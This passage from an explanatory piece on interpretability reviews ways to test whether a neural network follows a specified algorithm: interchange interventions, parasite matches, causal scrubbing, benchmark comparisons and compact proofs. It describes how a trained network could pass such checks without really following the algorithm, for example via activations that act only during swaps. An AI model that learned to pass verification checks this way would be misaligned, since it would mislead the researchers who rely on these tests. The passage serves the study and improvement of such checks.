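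Nobody would believe that gender determines verb number, so this false match does no harm. The second experiment looked for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might compute a "carry" variable that records whether the last digits add up to more than 9. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible map succeeded.

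Two further tests suggest that this was a parasite too. The same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy, although no sensible way of adding numbers uses a carry to add 7. Deleting the two coordinates that the map had found lowered the model's own arithmetic accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence but not proof, since networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Llama may also represent the carry somewhere else, in a form that no linear map can find.

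Sutter and colleagues recommend checking for parasites rather than giving up on flexible maps, and their experiments suggest a simple way to do it. Before trusting a match, a researcher can use the same method to look for an absurd variable. If the method finds that variable just as easily, the match is weak evidence that the network follows the specified algorithm. However, they define "causally unrelated" directions only informally, so researchers may disagree about which matches are parasites.

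### Fixing the alignment map before training

Most of these objections are about maps found by searching a network after training. Interchange intervention training usually sets the map first, for example by assigning a variable to one quarter of a layer, and then changes the weights to fit it.

| Objection | Map found by search | Simple map fixed before training |
|---|---|---|
| An unrestricted map can match anything | Applies unless researchers restrict the map | Does not apply |
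| Parasite features | Applies, even to linear maps | Does not apply |
| Effects through idle activations | Applies | Training could still create them |
| Several algorithms fit the same network | Applies | Applies |

In the gender example, a designer who fixed the map in advance would assign "gender" to g itself. Copying +1 into g leaves n at −1, so the verb remains "is" and the network correctly fails the test. The network would pass only if training made g influence the verb, and that link would then be in the weights rather than in the map.

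Training could still create a path that operates only during swaps. Suppose the agent from the coin example stores the coin's position twice, in an activation A in the alignment map and in an unassigned activation B. It moves right when A and B agree, and heads for the position in A when they differ. They never differ on an ordinary run, so the agent then always moves right, even past a coin in the middle of a level. It would still pass every swap of A between training levels, because the copied A differs from B unless both levels have the coin in the same place. It would also pass swaps of B alone, and therefore strict interchange training, which swaps unassigned activations too. Copying A and B together from the same source exposes the problem, because they then agree and the agent moves right even if the position in A is to its left. Gradient descent may never produce such an agent, but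 a loss based on separate swaps would not penalise it.

Fixing the map also makes the test one-sided, because a network that fails may still follow the algorithm using other activations. In practice, a fixed map can still involve some search. Geiger and colleagues found that the choice of map strongly affected their results, and a developer who trains with ten different maps and reports the best has done a small search. Later training can also move a variable to other activations. The developer would then have to search for it in the finished network, and the objections to searched maps would apply again.

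### When training has optimised the score

A high score is weaker evidence that a network follows the algorithm if the developer trained the network to get one. Suppose that half of candidate networks follow the target algorithm and that these always pass the test. If 1% of the other networks pass by luck, a network that passes has a 99% chance of following the algorithm. If training on the score instead leads half of the others to pass, the chance is 67%. The same applies to distributed alignment search, which optimises a map against the score that researchers then report.

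Part of the remedy is to test on interventions that training did not use. These should differ from the training swaps in kind, since new random pairs from the same inputs only show that the network has not memorised individual pairs. A tester could use inputs from outside the training distribution, swap two variables at once when training swapped them singly, or set a variable to a value that no training input produces. The 0.03% bound then applies to the new kind of intervention, though still not to any other kind. (A separate proposal is to reserve some interpretability tools for testing.)

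The score also doesn't measure how the network computes the activations assigned to a variable. In the extreme case, the target algorithm has a single variable, "the string is valid", assigned to an entire layer. A swap then replaces everything in that layer, so the network gives its answer for the source input. Any accurate network therefore passes, whatever rule it uses to judge the strings. A target algorithm constrains the network only to the extent that it divides the computation among several variables and assigns them to different activations. Even then, the network can compute each variable in any way that gives the right values on the sampled inputs.

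### Changing everything except the variable

Chan and colleagues introduced a stricter test called causal scrubbing in 2022. It keeps each variable's value instead of changing it, replaces everything that should not matter, and checks that the network performs as well as before. For each part of the network that is supposed to represent a variable, the tester copies in activations from a random input on which the variable has the same value. Activations for parts that are supposed to be irrelevant can come from any input.

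This can detect extra information inside a variable's activations, such as the leak in the earlier knee X-ray example. That model got nine of ten patients right because its value for "bone spurs" was slightly lower for the one patient with spurs and mild arthritis than for the four with spurs and severe arthritis. If "bone spurs" means only yes or no, the five values should be interchangeable. When a tester gives each of these patients a value drawn at random from the five, the model calls each case severe with 80% probability and gets an average of 4 · 0.8 + 1 · 0.2 = 3.4 of them right instead of 5. It still gets four of the other five patients right, so overall accuracy falls from 90% to 74%, which reveals the leak.

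Causal scrubbing uses only activations that the sampled inputs produce, so it can miss behaviour on unusual inputs. A very vague hypothesis also passes easily, because if everything is supposed to matter, the tester isn't allowed to replace anything.

### Testing the tests on known systems

Méloux and colleagues tested which measures can be trusted by comparing more than thirty of them on ten systems whose correct high-level descriptions were already known. The systems included a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, the MOS 6502 computer chip, and a transformer compiled by Tracr. For each system, they also wrote incorrect descriptions that a good measure should rule out. Measures that only compare outputs, or only check what information the activations contain, did not reliably distinguish the correct descriptions from the incorrect ones.

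They also planted subtle errors in six small test cases, and interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. Their version of the score may not match the original. They report that it detected an error involving a state that no input can reach, and missed a case in which the description had the wrong causal direction. Under the definition that Geiger and colleagues use, the score should miss the first error and detect the second, so the total would still be two out of six.

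The measure that Méloux and colleagues propose, causal abstraction error, detected all six. It differs from the usual score in several ways:

- The tester chooses values for the algorithm's variables directly, so the test can include values that no ordinary input produces.
- One intervention can set several variables at once.
- Some interventions also add random noise to activations that should have no effect.

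The noise was essential in a case where the output depended on m and on two unassigned variables, a and b. These two variables affected the output only when they differed, which never happened unless someone disturbed them, so versions of the measure without the noise missed the error.

For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a correct description from an incorrect one almost every time, but the incorrect descriptions usually failed often. To study rarer errors, Méloux and colleagues compiled transformers that rank the items in a list, and wrote a description that was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. For a list of ℓ items, this error occurs with probability 1/ℓ, and detecting it reliably took about 2.5ℓ interventions. The number needed depended on how rare the error was, not on the transformer's size. This is encouraging for large networks, but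 an error on one input in a million would still take millions of interventions to find.

Unlike swaps, causal abstraction error requires the designer to state which activations correspond to each value of each variable. Compiling a network provides this map, but a developer who trains one usually doesn't have it. The measure also doesn't rule out contrived maps. In one of the six cases, the noise sometimes pushed the system into states it would never normally reach, which made the correct description look worse. The only neural networks in the benchmark were compiled, so its results may not carry over to trained ones.

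### Comparing a network with known implementations

A tester can also compare a network with others that are known to follow the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* does this without requiring anyone to write the algorithm down. Given two networks, the method makes a variant of the first by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then asks whether the variant's activations resemble those of the first network more than those of the second. If the two networks follow the same algorithm, the answer should be yes only about half of the time. After n rounds with a comparison in each direction, the score is

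congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of times that the answer was yes. If the networks are always distinguishable, s is 2n and the score is 0. If the answers are like coin flips, s is about n and the score is close to 1.

The first test used six handwritten programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list and two count. Pairs of networks that followed the same program had high scores. The average was 0.43 for pairs that followed different sorting programs, and 0.01 when one network sorted and the other counted. Another test used GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which had to complete sentences with the right name. The average was 0.73 between GPT-2 models, 0.92 between Pythia models, and 0.13 across the two families.

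A developer could use this method to compare a trained network with a compiled version of its specification. However, the 600 networks in the first test came from strict interchange training, so the calibration assumes that such training produces networks that follow their programs. A high score would be statistical evidence of similarity, but it would not guarantee anything about a particular input.

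### Proofs of performance

Only a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. A brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input, which quickly becomes impractical. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four integers from 1 to 64. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. For example, if a network finds the largest number in a list by paying more attention to larger numbers, a proof might check pairs of numbers instead of whole lists, and there are only 64² = 4,096 pairs.

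Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed this idea on small transformers that return the largest of several numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A program V, called a verifier, receives the network's weights θ and an explanation E, and calculates a minimum accuracy that the network is certain to reach:

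accuracy of the network ≥ V(θ, E)

A good explanation gives a lower bound close to the network's true accuracy and takes little computation to verify. If the explanation leaves out something important, the verifier has to assume the worst about it, and the bound falls. The bound therefore measures the explanation as well as the network. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of their networks led to shorter proofs, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

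The networks had one layer, with an attention step but no feed-forward step and no normalisation. The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Trained weights deviate in many small ways from the clean pattern that an explanation describes. If 100 of these deviations each change a score by 0.1 in a random direction, they will mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 1. A proof has to allow for the worst case, where they all point the same way and total 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost always be correct, but the proof cannot show it. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting guarantees about typical cases instead, which would give up some of the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

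Complete guarantees are easier to get when the network is designed for them. Designers could check every possible transition in the graph networks restricted to a small set of states, and Sah's arithmetic circuit came with a proof because a person had chosen its weights. A compact proof for an ordinarily trained network guarantees accuracy on a given distribution of inputs. It uses an account of the mechanism, but it doesn't prove that the network works that way on inputs outside that distribution.

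Nobody has a complete account of the mechanisms inside a large language model, but checking a process-level target requires only part of one. Swaps can test whether a named variable has the specified effects, and researchers have performed them in models with 8 billion parameters. However, a designer who wants to prevent an unintended goal must also show that nothing outside the target drives the model's behaviour. That requires something much closer to a complete account, because the unwanted influence could be anywhere in the network.
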